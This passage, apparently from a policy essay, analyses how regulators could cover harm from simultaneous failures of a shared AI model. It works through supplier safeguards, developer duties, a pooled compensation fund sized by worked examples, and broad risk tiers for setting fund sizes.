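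Two regulators could also count the same money twice. Suppose a shared fault causes 50 units of harm in the EU and 50 in the United States, and each regulator relies on the same fund of 30. Each expects 20 units to go unpaid. Their estimates add up to 40, but 70 would go unpaid. To avoid this, regulators would have to divide the fund by territory in advance or recognise a single calculation.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine suppliers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting access is the strongest of these powers, but suddenly blocking the shared model would cut off A, B and C on the same day. Unless the model is doing immediate harm, the Commission should phase the restriction in and check that customers' backups work.

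### One possible design

The regulator could combine the earlier methods by starting with safeguards on the shared model, then setting a minimum duty for each developer, and finally using a pooled fund for what remains. The table applies this order to the running example, assuming that the supplier can prevent half of the shared faults and each developer can prevent half of its own.

| Step | Yearly chance of a shared fault | Yearly chance that each developer fails alone | Expected shortfall of unpaid harm |
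|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 1% | 63.3 |
| The supplier prevents half of the shared faults | 0.5% | 1% | 48.3 |
| Each developer prevents half of its own faults | 0.5% | 0.5% | 33.3 |
| Each developer holds 10 units of ring-fenced cover | 0.5% | 0.5% | 23.3 |
| The regulator adds a pooled fund of 30 units | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10 |

The last line can be checked by hand. A shared fault causes 100 units of harm, of which ring-fenced cover pays 30 and the pool pays 30, so 40 go unpaid. If A fails alone, its own cover pays 10 and the pool pays 30, leaving 20 unpaid. The other failures leave nothing unpaid. The expected shortfall is therefore (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20) / 3 = 10.

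With the safeguards, the developers and the pool hold 60 units of cover in total, compared with 75 without them. Whether saving 15 units is worthwhile depends on what the safeguards cost.

The regulator still has to divide the pool's 30 units. It could charge each member for the payouts it is likely to cause, splitting payouts from shared faults equally between the supplier and the developer concerned, as Shapley allocation did. The supplier would contribute 5.6 units, A 15.3 and B 9.1. C would contribute nothing, because its own 10 units cover all the harm it can cause. Members should pay in advance, since a shared fault could leave them all short of money at once.

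Safeguards come first because the fund can't make irreversible harm acceptable. Suppose a tenth of shared faults cause such harm, and the regulator caps the yearly chance of that harm at 0.01%. The supplier's safeguards reduce the chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, still five times the limit. The regulator would have to require more prevention or forbid the most dangerous uses, however large the fund.

The EU could try the first step under existing law by treating simultaneous failure as part of the supplier's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. That would work best where the fault involves one of the code's four risks. The minimum duty for every developer and the compulsory fund would need new legislation. California and New York would need new legislation for all three steps, because their laws rely on frameworks that developers write for themselves.

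### False precision and broad tiers

A real regulator could not produce figures as exact as those in the table. Nobody can observe whether the supplier has cut the chance of a shared fault from 1% to 0.5%, since ten years without one would be unsurprising in either case. With the other figures unchanged, the regulator needs a pool of about 11 units if the true chance is 0.1%, and about 43 if it is 1%. Publishing a requirement of 30.0 would hide this fourfold range, and a developer that challenged the figure in court might well win.

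This is the most serious objection to the design, and better mathematics won't remove it. But the regulator may not need an exact figure, because it could sort shared models into a few broad tiers and set one fund size for each.

| Regulator's judgement of the yearly chance of a shared fault | Pooled fund |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.3% | 20 |
| Above 0.3% and up to 0.5% | 30 |
| Above 0.5% and up to 1% | 45 |

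Each fund keeps the expected shortfall at or below 10 throughout its tier. The regulator can then use drills, incident reports and the supplier's test results to justify its judgement about which tier a model belongs in, without having to defend a precise estimate. The capital surcharge on the largest banks already works this way.

Tiers for individual developers would also reduce the problem of equal treatment. If one tier ran from 30 to 40 units, A's duty would stay the same when B joined the shared model and A's share rose from 35 to 38.9. But the same tier would remove A's reward for leaving the shared model, because A's duty wouldn't change when its share fell from 38.9 to 33.3. The regulator could correct this with a fixed discount for any developer that shows, in a realistic test, that its product keeps working safely without the most widely used model.

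Developers near a tier boundary will still argue about which tier they belong in, and the tiers themselves may be wrong. If the true chance of a shared fault were 2%, a fund of 45 would leave an expected shortfall of 17.5, while a fund of 55 would bring it back to 10. With so little evidence, a regulator might reasonably require the larger fund and accept the cost of the extra ten units.
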